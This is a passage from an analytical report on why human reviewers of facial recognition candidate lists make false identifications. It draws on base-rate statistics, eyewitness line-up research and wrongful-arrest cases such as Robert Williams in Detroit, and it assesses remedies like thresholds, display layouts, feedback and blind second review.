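When matches were rare, the volunteers wrongly accepted a smaller share of the mismatched pairs. But they saw many more of these pairs, so false identifications rose from 70 to 99. True identifications fell from 400 to 70, mostly because there were fewer matches to find.

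If their behaviour had not changed, they would have made 80 true and 126 false identifications at 10% prevalence, so the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the share of correct identifications from 85% to 39%. Their extra caution raised that share to 41% but made them miss ten more matches.

The 70% hit rate is imprecise because it is based on so few matching pairs, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. If the hit rate were 60%, 38% of identifications would be correct, and if it were 80%, 45% would be.

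These figures are for single pairs, so they exclude the mistake of choosing the wrong face from a list that contains the right one. They cannot be used as estimates for lists of 8 or 50 candidates.

### Accuracy figures from balanced tests

Eyewitness researchers have studied the same problem in police line-ups, where a witness looks at one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Most laboratory studies include the culprit in half of the line-ups. In real line-ups, the police sometimes have the wrong suspect, and nobody knows exactly how often.

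Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, set out the calculation using odds:

odds of guilt after an identification = odds of guilt before it × (chance of identifying a guilty suspect ÷ chance of identifying an innocent one)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* gives an example in which witnesses identify 50% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones, a ratio of 5. If half of the suspects are guilty, the odds before the identification are 1 to 1, so an identified suspect is five times as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a balanced experiment, this ratio equals the odds of guilt after an identification, so the two are easy to confuse. If only 10% of suspects were guilty, the same identification would give odds of 5 to 9, or a 36% chance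 of guilt.

Even very accurate identifications can become unreliable when true matches are rare. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, report that about 97% of high-confidence suspect identifications were correct when half of the line-ups contained the culprit. If witnesses behaved the same way when fewer line-ups contained the culprit, that figure would be 78% with culprits in 10% of line-ups and about 7% with culprits in 1 in 400.

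An accuracy figure from a face search test is even harder to transfer to a different prevalence, because reviewers can also choose the wrong face from a list that contains the target. From the 42% in the first table, the odds formula would predict 7% at 10% prevalence, but the full calculation gives 10%. Overall accuracy is even less useful. At a prevalence of 1 in 400, a reviewer who rejected every list would miss every match but still score 99.75%.

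Testers therefore need to report h, m and a separately, so that an agency can combine them with its own match prevalence. The result is still only an estimate, because reviewers may behave differently when matches are rarer.

A balanced test is still a fair way to compare two procedures if one finds more true matches and also makes fewer false identifications. Wixted and Mickes (2015) illustrate this with 100 guilty and 1,000 innocent suspects. Witnesses identify 67 of the guilty and 100 of the innocent from line-ups, but they identify 420 of the innocent when shown only the suspect. Wixted and Mickes argue that line-ups sort suspects better whatever share of them are guilty, which eyewitness researchers call the base rate. But only 40% of the people identified from these line-ups would be guilty, compared with 87% if half the suspects were guilty.

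Line-ups also have a protection that face searches lack. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, only about one in six wrong choices will be the suspect, and police know that any choice of a filler is an error. On a candidate list, any face could be the right one, so every wrong choice can put somebody under suspicion. With h = 0.5, a = 0.5 and 10% prevalence, a suspect identified from a six-person line-up would have a 40% chance of being guilty, while a candidate chosen from a face search would have a 10% chance of being the right person.

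### Prevalence in which searches?

Match prevalence varies across an agency's work. Lindsay, Bertrand and Smith argue in *The Importance of Knowing How a Person Became the Suspect* that researchers should speak of "base rates" in the plural. A man a witness has known for ten years is more likely to be guilty than a stranger stopped because he fits a vague description. An identification of the stranger therefore deserves less trust, even if both witnesses are equally good at recognising faces.

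The same applies to face searches, where prevalence varies with the type of crime and the gallery.

The prevalence must also be measured among the lists that reviewers see. In the earlier example of a passport office with a threshold, only one search in 1,000 was for a person already on file, but one in 25 of the lists that reached a reviewer contained a true match. The correct prevalence is therefore one in 25. With h = 0.5, m = 0.2 and a = 0.1, this gives a 16% chance that an identification is right, whereas one in 1,000 would give 0.5%. However, a would probably be higher for candidates who have passed a threshold.

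Repeated attempts to identify the same person also lower the average chance that a suspect is the right one. Lindsay and colleagues point out that if a witness to a crime with one culprit sees n line-ups, each with a different suspect, the culprit can be in at most one, so the average base rate for those line-ups cannot exceed 1/n. Of 117 Canadian police officers surveyed, 42% had shown a witness more than one such line-up in the past year. If detectives search three databases for one man and get a different name from each, at least two of the names are wrong.

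The closest eyewitness equivalent to a face search is a mug book, a large collection of photographs of people with past arrests that police show to witnesses when they have no suspect. In both cases, people look through many faces without any other reason to suspect a particular one. Lindsay and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 95% of witnesses to a staged crime chose at least one innocent person from several hundred photographs. Witnesses chose innocent people about eight times as often as they chose the culprit. These rates don't apply to face searches, because the witnesses had to rely on memory, while a search reviewer can look at the probe throughout.

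For line-ups, researchers have found a way to estimate the base rate, the share that contain a guilty suspect, without knowing who is guilty. Witnesses who choose a filler are known to be wrong, and they do so more often if their memories are poor or if few suspects are guilty. Their confidence helps to separate these two explanations, because poor memory makes witnesses less sure when they identify a suspect, while a low base rate has much less effect. A model based on this reasoning gave an estimate of 35% for line-ups in a study with the Houston police. Wixted and Mickes know of no other quantitative estimate from real police work. When they tested the model on experiments where the true shares were 50% and 61%, it gave 45% and 60%.

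This method would be risky for face searches. Cohen and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 identifications and found that it worked well for fair line-ups but poorly when the suspect stood out. On the full data set, it overestimated low base rates, which are the main concern in face searches. The method also needs fillers. An agency could use photographs of people who were in prison on the day of the crime as fillers, but they would have to resemble the probe as closely as the other candidates do.

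### When is a weak lead useful?

Agencies respond to these low percentages by saying that a search result is only a lead. The Los Angeles sheriff's department (LASD) policy, *Use of Facial Recognition*, forbids staff to arrest or identify anyone based on a search result alone. Perritt, writing in a law journal, defends face searches by arguing that investigators use the results to decide whom to check for opportunity, means, motive, fingerprints or DNA.

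Treating an identification as a lead works well when the next step takes little time or money, does little harm to an innocent person and can rule that person out. If each lead has a 10% chance of being right, detectives who follow up ten will find the right person once on average. That may be well worth the effort in a murder case with no other suspects, especially if they can eliminate the other nine people by checking prison records or comparing DNA already on file. Arresting all ten would be a terrible choice, because on average nine of them would be innocent.

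Even a 1.2% chance that a flagged application is fraudulent may be acceptable at a passport office. Examiners would have to check about 80 flagged applications for each fraud they found. At ten minutes per check, that is roughly 13 hours of work, and an innocent applicant might never notice the check. If the chance were 0.25%, finding one fraud would take 400 checks and about 67 hours.

The weaker the lead, the stronger the other evidence has to be. Cohen and colleagues use a 95% probability of guilt to represent proof beyond reasonable doubt, although courts do not set a fixed number. The next table shows how strong the other evidence must be to reach 95%, assuming that the probe shows the culprit. A strength of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as likely to turn up if the candidate is the culprit as if the candidate is innocent. The last column uses their example of a good witness,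 who identifies 46% of guilty suspects and 3% of innocent ones, which gives a strength of about 15.

| Chance that the lead is right | Strength needed to reach 95% | Chance after the good witness identifies the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 27 | 92% |
| 10% | 180 | 62% |
| 1.2% | 1,500 | 16% |
| 0.25% | 7,600 | 4% |

The figures in the last column are too high for a face search, because they assume that an innocent suspect is no more likely than a filler to look like the culprit. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts face searches with fingerprints. Investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint, but they had no reason to expect him to look like the real bomber. A face search selects people because they look like the person in the probe, so a witness may make the same mistake as the software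 and the reviewer. If the resemblance raised the witness's chance of identifying an innocent candidate from 3% to 23%, the strength of the identification would fall to 2, and a lead with a 10% chance of being correct would rise to only about 18%.

Further evidence must therefore come from something other than the face. DNA, fingerprints, stolen goods or phone records can distinguish the culprit from a lookalike. Comparing the same two photographs again adds very little, although Garvie (2023) describes a case in which the detective did nothing else before a wrongful arrest. In draft guidance quoted by Fitzgerald, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group tells police not to arrest on the lead alone or rely on an eyewitness identification as the only corroboration.

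If a shoplifter leaves no fingerprints and the shop has only a few seconds of video, police may have only the face to connect a candidate with the theft. Calling the search result a lead does not make it more reliable. Unless police find other evidence, they should leave the case unsolved.

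## What happens after a wrong candidate is passed on?

An innocent candidate is in danger only if the people who handle the case next believe the identification. A second reviewer may check it, a detective may look for other evidence, and a witness may look at the candidate's photograph. Most of these checks are not independent of the search, because they involve looking at the same face that led the search to pick the candidate. If they were independent, few innocent people would be wrongly identified by all of them.

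Additional reviewers catch fewer wrong candidates when the same lookalikes tend to fool all of them. Suppose three people in turn compare a candidate with the probe, and each accepts 20% of wrong candidates. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.8% of wrong candidates. Now suppose that one wrong candidate in ten is a close lookalike whom each person accepts 90% of the time, and that each person accepts about 12% of the others. Their average error rate is still 20%, but all three would now accept about 7.5% of wrong candidates, nine times as many. The third person would approve 79% of the wrong candidates that the first two accepted, because most of those are lookalikes.

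### Why a witness may choose the same person

The fillers in a photo line-up protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken choices away from him, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*. They can't do this if he looks much more like the culprit than they do.

A face search may pick an innocent man out of millions because he resembles the culprit. An officer who chooses lineup fillers by hand is unlikely to find five others who look as similar. When police suspect an innocent man for another reason, such as a fingerprint, as with Brandon Mayfield, or a spiteful anonymous tip, he need not look like the culprit. The witness should then be about as likely to pick any one of five fillers who fit the witness's description as to pick him.

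Tips can cause the same problem if they rest on appearance, such as a call from somebody who thinks they recognise a neighbour in a security camera still. Fitzgerald makes this point about sightings in the street and composite sketches. In one of his examples, a crime victim saw Thomas Haynesworth in the street and accused him, and four other victims then picked him from line-ups. All five were wrong and may have been responding to the same resemblance, even though their agreement looked like strong evidence.

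### Line-up experiments with a lookalike

Some researchers build line-ups around a lookalike on purpose. In *Effects of cannabis on eyewitness memory*, people watched a video of a robbery and later saw six photographs. In the line-ups without the robber, the innocent suspect was the filler whom raters had judged most like him. The researchers call this a "worst-case scenario", yet the line-ups passed a standard fairness test, in which people who have not seen the crime try to pick out the suspect from a description. These people would notice if only one man had a beard, but they don't know what the robber looks like, so they wouldn't notice if one man had the robber's nose and jaw.

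*Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 237 participants and videos of six real crimes. When the culprit was absent, a "high-similarity" innocent suspect took the culprit's place. The similarity was only relative, as the faces' average ratings ranged from about 17 to 35 on a scale of 0 to 100. A search of millions of photographs would presumably find much closer lookalikes. An open-source face recognition program told guilty and innocent suspects apart better than the witnesses did, but it compared each probe with only six faces.

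*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* tested how 8,925 people responded to lineups in which a distinctive suspect stood out. Participants became more willing to identify the suspect and worse at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones. Greater willingness alone would have been a trade-off, with more culprits caught but more innocent people accused. The finding applies to face searches only by analogy, because a suspect can stand out without looking like the culprit.

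Police instructions also affect how often witnesses choose someone from a line-up that doesn't include the culprit. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023) describes a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine in which students saw a staged act of vandalism and later viewed a live line-up of five people. When the vandal was absent, 33% of students chose somebody if they were told that he might not be there, compared with 78% if the instructions suggested that he was. The groups probably had only about 25 students each, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

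That experiment did not use a lookalike, but its results allow a rough estimate of the effect one might have. The table assumes that a lookalike attracts three fifths of all mistaken choices, instead of the one fifth expected if all five people resemble the culprit equally.

| Chance that a witness picks the innocent suspect (culprit absent) | Suspect no more similar than the fillers | Suspect is a lookalike |
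|---|---|---|
| Told that the culprit may be absent | 7% | 20% |
| Led to think that the culprit is present | 16% | 47% |

The three-fifths share is hypothetical, and a lookalike might also tempt witnesses who would otherwise have chosen nobody. But the risks multiply, because a detective who tells a witness that face recognition has found a suspect may be adding a suggestive instruction to a line-up that already makes the wrong choice more likely.

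Seeing a lookalike may also harm the case against the real culprit. In *Digital Detectives*, participants who saw a lookalike on social media after watching a crime were less likely to identify the culprit in a later line-up. The study found no significant effect when the culprit was not in the line-up.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, which he did not commit. His lawsuit against the city produced an unusually detailed public record of a face search.

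*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images, including mugshots and current and expired driving licence photos. Two algorithms each returned 243 images, the fixed number for that system. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list. The other list did not include him, and neither list included his current licence photo, although it was among the images searched.

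The police also sent the probe to the FBI's system, which returned no candidates. Michigan staff testified that the FBI's system always sent them either 50 faces or none. King suggests the image was too poor for the system to extract reliable features. He estimates the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Software companies had told him they could work with about 35 pixels if everything else was nearly ideal.

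Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who reviewed the lists, explained her choice in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She usually compared about the first 25 faces when the probe was clear, and up to about 150 when it was less clear. She could not remember how many she had compared in this case, or whether she had continued after reaching Williams. She wrote reports only on comparisons that produced a lead, so there is no record of why she rejected anyone else.

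Coulson said she had found enough similarities to make Williams a lead. She listed more than a dozen, including "I loved the tip of his nose". But one would expect similarities in the ninth-closest of 49 million images, whether or not it shows the right man. Differences would have been more informative, but few could have been visible. Her comparison form covers 13 features, and King counts only five that are not marked as hidden by something.

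She knew Williams was missing from the other list but did nothing with that information, and no rule required her to. One of the two algorithms dated from about 2011, so its failure to return him is weak evidence against the match. The absence of his newer licence photo is stronger evidence. King estimates that the two licences dated from 2013 and 2017. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photo, taken closer to the theft, should normally have been the better match. Because the probe was so poor, the photo's absence was a reason for doubt but not proof of a mistake.

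Coulson then sent the result for review to a more senior colleague, who approved it four minutes later. The colleague received the probe and the chosen photograph but not the candidate lists, so she could not see that Williams ranked ninth or that one list did not include him. She also knew what Coulson had concluded.

Detroit detectives next put Williams's current licence photo in a set of six. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers for Williams, says a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The shop, Shinola, did not want to make its employees appear in court, so the detectives showed the photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She compared the photographs with a still from the video.

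The lineup was another face comparison using the same footage and did not test anyone's memory of the thief. Kovera, whom Williams's lawyers also hired, reports that the contractor took seven minutes to choose Williams. The contractor already knew that face recognition had produced a suspect, and the lead detective was in the room. Kovera also objects that the other people in the lineup did not come from a face search and so looked less like the thief than Williams did.

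The request for an arrest warrant said that face recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief. The computer match and the witness's identification both came from the resemblance between Williams and a blurred image, but they would have looked to the magistrate like two separate pieces of evidence.

Evidence unrelated to his face could have cleared him. The complaint says that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and that police had a number plate from related thefts that did not lead to him. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

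King notes that nothing guaranteed the thief was in the gallery. A thief who lived in Michigan was probably in it, given how many licence photos it held, but could still have ranked too low to appear on either list. The thief could even have been in one of the 486 images. The case is certainly a false identification, but nobody can say whether the list was target-absent without knowing who the thief was.

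### Trevis Williams in New York

In February 2025, a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). In April, police arrested Trevis Williams, whose case is unrelated to the one in Detroit. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police were looking for, and he spent two days in jail (Cranmore, 2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*).

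In one man's case in New York, an intelligence unit found a possible match hours after the main search unit had reported none. According to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), the detective recorded the match as coming from the main unit. Anyone who relied on that record would not have known that the two units had reached different answers.

Police had a mugshot of Trevis Williams from an earlier misdemeanour arrest. If it was in the gallery of arrest and parole photographs that the main unit searches, that unit either did not see him on its list or correctly rejected him. A further search then replaced the correct "no match" with a false identification. Searching again after a "no match" generally carries this risk. If each search for someone who isn't in the gallery has a 30% chance of producing a false identification, two independent searches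 have a 51% chance of producing at least one.

Accounts differ on how many candidates there were. ZME Science reported that the algorithm returned six possible matches, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. Atlanta Black Star reported that the woman saw Williams's photograph with five others that police had chosen, so the six men may have been the line-up rather than the candidate list. According to a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, the department's system listed 200 or more candidates per search, but the intelligence unit may have used other software or settings.

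Unlike the security contractor in Detroit, this witness had seen the culprit. She still chose the wrong man, and a detective noted that she was confident. If the six men were the line-up, the fillers had hair and beards like Williams's, but as far as is known, only he was there because of a face search. The photographs also showed little of the men's height or build, which would have ruled Williams out immediately. The detectives had her description and could have compared his height and build with it themselves.

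| | Robert Williams | Trevis Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates returned | 486 images, in two lists of 243 | Unclear |
| Position of the arrested man | Ninth on one list, absent from the other | Unknown |
| Who reviewed the search | One examiner saw the lists; a senior colleague saw only the chosen pair | An examiner chose him; it is unclear whether anyone checked the choice |
| Was the culprit in the gallery? | Unknown | Unknown |

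### The same pattern in other cases

Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of her lawsuit, says that the warrant application relied on only two investigative steps, the face search and a photo line-up. Police had placed Woodruff, whom the search had chosen, among five fillers they had picked by hand. The ACLU argues that these fillers "necessarily" looked less like the culprit. "Necessarily" is a little too strong, since an officer could find a closer lookalike by luck, but the claim would be true of most line-ups put together this way. The brief says the investigating officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody.

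Fitzgerald describes a case reported in February 2026, in which a search wrongly matched a probe image to Beau Burgess and an eyewitness then picked him from a set of photographs. Fitzgerald does not say how many candidates the search returned or where Burgess ranked.

Warnings did not prevent these arrests. The report on Robert Williams carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, and police had received similar warnings in most of the known cases, according to the ACLU of Maryland. A detective can follow such a warning by holding a line-up and still have no evidence beyond facial resemblance. Detroit police agreed in a 2024 settlement not to make arrests based on line-ups generated from a face search (Fortune, 2024).

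### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

Nobody knows how many innocent people police have arrested after face searches. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition, from police departments in 15 states. Police had routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches, so someone wrongly arrested may never learn that a search was involved. Other wrongful arrests may go unrecognized because the person pleads guilty to a minor charge or has no alibi.

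The known cases are also not typical of false identifications. They tend to come to light when something makes the error obvious, such as a height difference of eight inches. If a witness rejects the candidate or a detective finds an alibi in time, there is no arrest and usually no news story. Witnesses confirmed the false match in all the cases described here, but this doesn't show that they usually do, because a case in which the witness picked no one would probably never have become known.

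It is also unclear what to divide the number of cases by. The ACLU's page *Williams v. City of Detroit* refers to three wrongful arrests in the city. If the police department ran about 120 searches a year, in line with its counts for 2021 and 2023, three wrongful arrests in five years would be one per 200 searches, or one per 20 leads if one search in ten produced a lead. Both rates would be too low if other wrongful arrests are unknown, and too high if the department ran many more searches before 2021. Neither rate would show how often reviewers choose somebody from a candidate list that doesn't include the person being sought.

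Percentages quoted in the Detroit case do not measure this either. The police chief at the time estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone, but this was not a measured rate. King calculates an error rate of 99.6% for a list of 243 different people that includes the right one, because the other 242 are wrong. Software that always put the right person first would have the same error rate if it returned a list that long.

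The settlement also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit would provide the total number of these cases, which is needed to calculate an error rate, and could reveal unreported wrongful arrests. The auditors would still need evidence other than facial resemblance to decide who was guilty. The audit would also not cover innocent people whom reviewers chose but for whom police never sought a warrant.

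## What helps reviewers reject every candidate?

A remedy is useful only if it reduces false identifications from target-absent lists without adding too many misses. White and colleagues' examiners did this, but agencies can't assign examiners to every search, so researchers have tested changes to the screen, the procedure and the feedback that might help ordinary reviewers.

Only a few of these tests used lists of faces. Most used pairs, and several made mismatches, rather than matches, the rare case, so they provide only indirect evidence about searches.

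### How many faces to show at once

Italian police search more than 10 million mugshots with a system called SARI, which always returns 50 candidates and gives each a similarity percentage. Officers can view the candidates eight or four at a time. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied this system to find out whether the layout affects accuracy. They tested 180 untrained people, most of them in their twenties.

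Each participant searched ten lists of 50 faces, and the target was missing from five of the lists. They studied the target's face for five seconds before each list appeared, and could then click on any candidate to see the two faces side by side. The researchers added a third layout with one face per screen. Some participants saw no similarity percentages, some saw them, and some saw them with instructions to ignore them.

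| | Eight faces per screen | Four faces | One face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose somebody from a target-absent list | 28% | 41% | 40% |
| – without percentages | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| – with percentages | 30% | 41% | 44% |
| – with percentages, told to ignore them | 22% | 46% | 52% |
| Chose nobody from a target-present list | 21% | 23% | 22% |

People made fewer false identifications with eight faces per screen than with four, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference between eight faces and one was only marginally significant (p = 0.076). Misses were almost equally common in all three layouts, so the eight-face layout did not reduce false identifications simply by making people reluctant to choose a face.

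This evidence is encouraging but limited. Everyone judged the same five target-absent lists, so one or two convincing lookalikes could account for much of the result. The paper also describes the larger grid as having eight faces in one passage and six in another, so there is some doubt about which layout did best.

The five-second study phase made the task partly a memory test. A police reviewer can keep the probe on the screen throughout, but these participants had to click to bring it back. That may have made the task especially hard for those who paged through 50 faces one by one.

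The one-face layout did badly only when the screen showed similarity percentages. Without them, it had the lowest rate of false identifications (24%). But each combination of layout and percentages had only 20 people, and the test for whether the percentages changed the effect of layout was not significant (p = 0.080), so the experiment can't establish that grids are better in general. It is more useful for the choice Italian officers have, between eight faces and four with percentages shown, because the larger grid did better there and apparently didn't increase missed matches.

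Naser and colleagues argue that telling people to ignore the percentages backfires because ignoring them uses up attention. The 52% in the one-face layout fits this explanation, but the 22% in the grid does not.

Research on eyewitnesses has often favoured showing faces one at a time. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* explains that in a sequential line-up, the witness must decide about each person before seeing the next. This is meant to stop witnesses from comparing the people and choosing whoever looks most like the culprit. Naser and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Lindsay and Wells in which this procedure greatly reduced false identifications when the culprit was absent, with little change in correct ones. But a 2011 review of 72 tests found that it reduced both correct and false identifications, so sequential line-ups may mainly make witnesses more cautious.

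The Italian experiment did not test that procedure, because participants could page back and forth and didn't have to decide about one face before seeing the next. They could still look for the best match. A proper test would require an answer for each face. That might reduce comparisons between candidates, but it would also turn one decision into 50, each with a chance of a false alarm.

Giving every candidate's photograph the same background may also help. Havard, Richter and Thirkettle (2019), in *Effects of Changes in Background Colour*, showed 22 university staff a face for five seconds and then, two seconds later, ten faces on green backgrounds. When the original face was not among the ten, people still chose somebody from 43% of the arrays if the greens varied slightly, as they do in some British line-up software, and from 39% if the greens were identical. The change in background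 had no reliable effect on how often they found the right person. This was a small memory experiment, but search software could easily make the backgrounds identical.

### Adding people known to be innocent

Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, tested whether line-up fillers could also protect innocent suspects when someone compares a suspect's photograph with a still from a video. Reviewers usually compare just those two images, but Yuen put the suspect's photograph among five fillers. An agency could use such a line-up after a face search to check the candidate the first reviewer chose.

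The 541 students in the experiment judged 14 single pairs and 14 six-person line-ups. Half of the pairs and half of the line-ups included the culprit. With single pairs, students accepted 83% of the true matches and 20% of the mismatches. With line-ups, they picked the culprit only 65% of the time when the culprit was present, and they picked someone from 59% of the line-ups without the culprit.

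Line-ups therefore made people much worse at rejecting every face. Their possible advantage is that most wrong choices fall on fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. If students had spread their wrong choices evenly over all six faces, they would have chosen an innocent suspect in only 10% of line-ups. But their choices clustered on about three plausible faces per line-up. An innocent suspect who was one of those three would have had a 23% risk of being chosen, slightly higher than with a single pair.

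The next table applies these rates to a case in which 10% of the suspects are guilty.

| Procedure | Guilty suspects chosen | Innocent suspects chosen | Chance that a chosen suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 83% | 20% | 32% |
| Line-up, all six faces equally plausible | 65% | 10% | 42% |
| Line-up, suspect among the plausible faces | 65% | 23% | 24% |

A candidate from a face search would probably fall in the bottom row, or do even worse, because the software selected that person for looking like the culprit. Equally close lookalikes would make better fillers, but they might also draw more choices away from guilty suspects, so missed matches could increase by more than the 18 percentage points in this experiment.

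Yuen also asked students, after each line-up, how sure they were that each face they had not chosen was not the culprit. These ratings helped separate guilty suspects from innocent ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they raised the line-up's score from 0.79 to 0.83. Single pairs still scored highest, at 0.85.

### Feedback

Reviewers seldom get feedback on whether they were right. In experiments with unequal numbers of matches and mismatches, feedback has mostly changed how willing people are to say "match" rather than how well they tell faces apart.

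Weatherford and colleagues found that feedback did not improve accuracy overall, whether students received it after every answer or only after mistakes. When one kind of pair made up 90% of the test, students who received feedback did better on the common kind and worse on the rare kind.

Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, also found that the rarity of one kind of pair affected people's answers only when they received feedback after each one. It changed how readily they judged two faces to be the same person, but not their ability to tell faces apart. The experiments made mismatches rare, so they are only indirect evidence about searches.

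Studies of other kinds of visual search have used rare targets, but not faces. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in baggage or abnormalities in medical images. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent". This shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. Prevalence had no consistent effect on people's ability to detect targets.

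Feedback after every answer apparently has much the same effect as telling reviewers that matches are rare. It should reduce false identifications from target-absent lists but increase misses, though no study in this group tested that on lists of faces. Weatherford and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which feedback made people better at matching faces, so it may still be useful in training, where the trainer can balance matching and mismatched pairs.

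### Advice from the software

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, adults in London judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were mismatches. The researchers told them that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again with help from an algorithm. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch".

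Both kinds of advice improved people's ability to tell faces apart by about the same amount. But those who saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match", so they missed more of the rare mismatches. Those who saw scores could tell when the algorithm was nearly undecided, and they changed their answers less in those cases. The algorithm was right about every pair, and nobody did as well, even though participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

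The experiment applies better to passport desks than to face searches. A long run of "match" verdicts made people more likely to say "match". Search reviewers might likewise become more likely to say "mismatch" after a long run of "mismatch" verdicts, but the researchers did not test this.

A more serious obstacle to using such advice on candidate lists is that the software can be wrong. The algorithm made no mistakes in this experiment, so people could only gain by following it. When the target is not on the list, however, every candidate above the threshold is a mistake by the software, and a verdict or score from the same software repeats that mistake. A different algorithm might disagree, which would give the reviewer a reason to doubt the match, as could have happened in Robert Williams's case.

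### Changes to procedure

Agencies could also change how they run searches and review the results. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but often without reviewers or without candidate lists.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost in missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists | Tested on reviewers: fewer false alarms than with 100 faces | The software leaves out the right person more often |
| Threshold that allows an empty list | Tested on software alone | 8% of matches in one UK test |
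| "None of these" answer | Standard in experiments, but people still choose wrongly | Probably small |
| Telling reviewers that matches are rare | Tested on pairs: false alarms of 11% rather than 14% | Hits of 70% rather than 80% |
| Blind second review | Recommended by professional guidance | The second reviewer rejects some true matches |
| Planted lists | Proposed for face searches | None if used only for measurement |

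Of the measures here, only a threshold can leave the reviewer with no candidates to reject. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for the software behind the UK's national police searches, using good photographs and a gallery of about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches for people in the gallery. With a threshold of 0.9, it returned the right person in 91.9% of those searches, and it returned nobody in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery.

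The rate of missed matches varied by race. At that threshold, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. Among people who were not in the gallery, a lower threshold of 0.8 produced false positives for 5.5% of Black people and 0.04% of White people.

Newer software may avoid most of this trade-off when the photographs are good. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the product that the Home Office chose as a replacement. On the same photographs, at a range of thresholds, the software found everyone in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not.

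Police searches will be harder because the national gallery is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. The test found no false positives in 3,914 searches, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. If false positives rise in proportion to gallery size, the rate in the national gallery could be as high as 8%. Blurred stills would also lower the scores of true matches, so any strict threshold would reject more of them.

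Giving reviewers a "none of these" option is sensible but not enough. The students in Yuen's study had a button for this beside every line-up, but still chose someone from 59% of the line-ups that didn't include the target. The instructions reviewers receive beforehand may matter more. In Malpass and Devine's eyewitness experiment, far fewer people chose wrongly after being told that the culprit might be absent. Search software could display a similar reminder above every candidate list, and an agency could measure its effect by showing it to a random half of its reviewers.

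An independent second review removes some false identifications, but also some true matches. Suppose a first reviewer finds the right person on half of the target-present lists and chooses somebody from half of the target-absent ones. A second reviewer then compares only the chosen face with the probe, and is as accurate as Yuen's students were on single pairs. Hits would fall from 50% to about 42%, and false identifications from target-absent lists from 50% to 10%. If the faces the first reviewer wrongly chooses are mainly close lookalikes, and the second reviewer accepts 80% of them, false identifications would fall only to 40%, and hits would still fall to about 42%.

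Yuen reports that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include more than 50 agencies and companies, recommends that the second examiner work without knowing the first one's opinion. This prevents the second examiner from deferring to the first, but it does not make a lookalike easier to reject. Hiding the first opinion may also achieve little if second examiners know they receive only faces a colleague has accepted. Mixing in some rejected faces would help to conceal which ones the colleague accepted.

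Two checks can also fail if people do them carelessly. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury after a face recognition system flagged him as a possible suspect. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers interviewed him. When he asked whether the suspect's picture looked anything like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance. If police had used the national system, a trained operator and an investigating officer should both have compared the photographs before the arrest.

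### Planting lists with known answers

To measure false identifications, an agency would need to plant candidate lists that omit the person being searched for. It could make these lists by searching for volunteers who are not in the gallery, or by removing a volunteer's own photographs from the results. The agency would then know that any choice a reviewer made was wrong. Planting known matches, as White and colleagues suggested, would measure only misses.

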